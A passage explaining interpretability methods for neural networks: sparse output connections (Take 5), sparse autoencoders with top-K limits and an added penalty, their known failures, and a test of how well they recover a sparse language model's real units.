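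*Take 5* (2023) limits the connections to the output instead. In an ordinary 50-layer ResNet, each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 features from the last hidden layer. *Take 5* allows each class only five of them. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, averaged over several training runs. When all classes also shared a single set of 50 features, accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Adding a loss term that encourages the features to differ from one another improved accuracy in all the sparse models.

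Limiting each class to five features makes a decision much shorter to describe, but the description is still ambiguous if one of the five responds to both feathers and sunsets. The limit applies to the weights after the features, so it cannot by itself ensure that each feature has one meaning. However, a classifier can drop almost all of its output connections with little loss of accuracy, so the limit could be combined with a method that acts on the units themselves.

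### Leaving the network alone

A sparse autoencoder avoids the conflict with accuracy by leaving the network unchanged and giving people a second model to read. For a layer whose activity x has 1,000 values, the autoencoder's list of features z might have 8,000 entries, with a limit of 32 active at once. It tries to rebuild x from those few:

z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c))  x′ = W₂z + b

Training adjusts the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b and c to make x′ as close to x as possible. People then try to interpret each feature in z much as they would a unit. The classifier keeps its accuracy, but its own units stay as mixed as before.

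Early sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty, which shrank the features' activity and left some of them dead. The top-K limit was meant to replace it. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) shows that a penalty can still help when combined with the limit. Suppose a feature has an activity of 6 on dogs and 2 on cats. It will miss the top 32 on most cat pictures but reach it on a few where little else is active. The limit alone does nothing to lower the 2. The paper's penalty adds up the activity of features that miss the top 32, leaving out those that don't reach it for any image in the batch, and so pushes the response to cats towards zero.

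The researchers tested this on the outputs of three image models, using two datasets, three values of K and three training runs for each combination. They mainly measured the average similarity of the images that activate a feature. For a classifier trained on labelled images, with K = 32 on ImageNet, this similarity rose from 0.346 to 0.474, while the share of variance that the autoencoder reconstructed rose from 77.6 to 78.0 per cent. For SigLIP2, another of the models, similarity rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. The features also became more class-specific in every combination tested on ImageNet. A penalty and a hard limit can therefore complement each other, but the experiments tested how a second model reconstructs an image model's outputs, not a classifier's accuracy or the clarity of its own units.

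Interpreting a network through a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, introduces errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several known failures of sparse autoencoders. Some features are dead or duplicate one another, and features can change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. In an ordinary network, it is hard to know whether the network computes with a clear feature or whether the feature is an artefact of the autoencoder.

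The language model with eight active units can be used to test whether a sparse autoencoder recovers the real units, because researchers know which units produced each output. They trained the autoencoder on one layer's output, with the right number of features and the right limit on how many could be active. It reconstructed the output with an error of only 3.8 per cent, but the average cosine similarity between a real unit's output direction and the nearest autoencoder feature was 0.465, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions would give about 0.24. A transcoder, a similar model that predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The autoencoder recovered the real units only roughly, even though the network was built to suit it.
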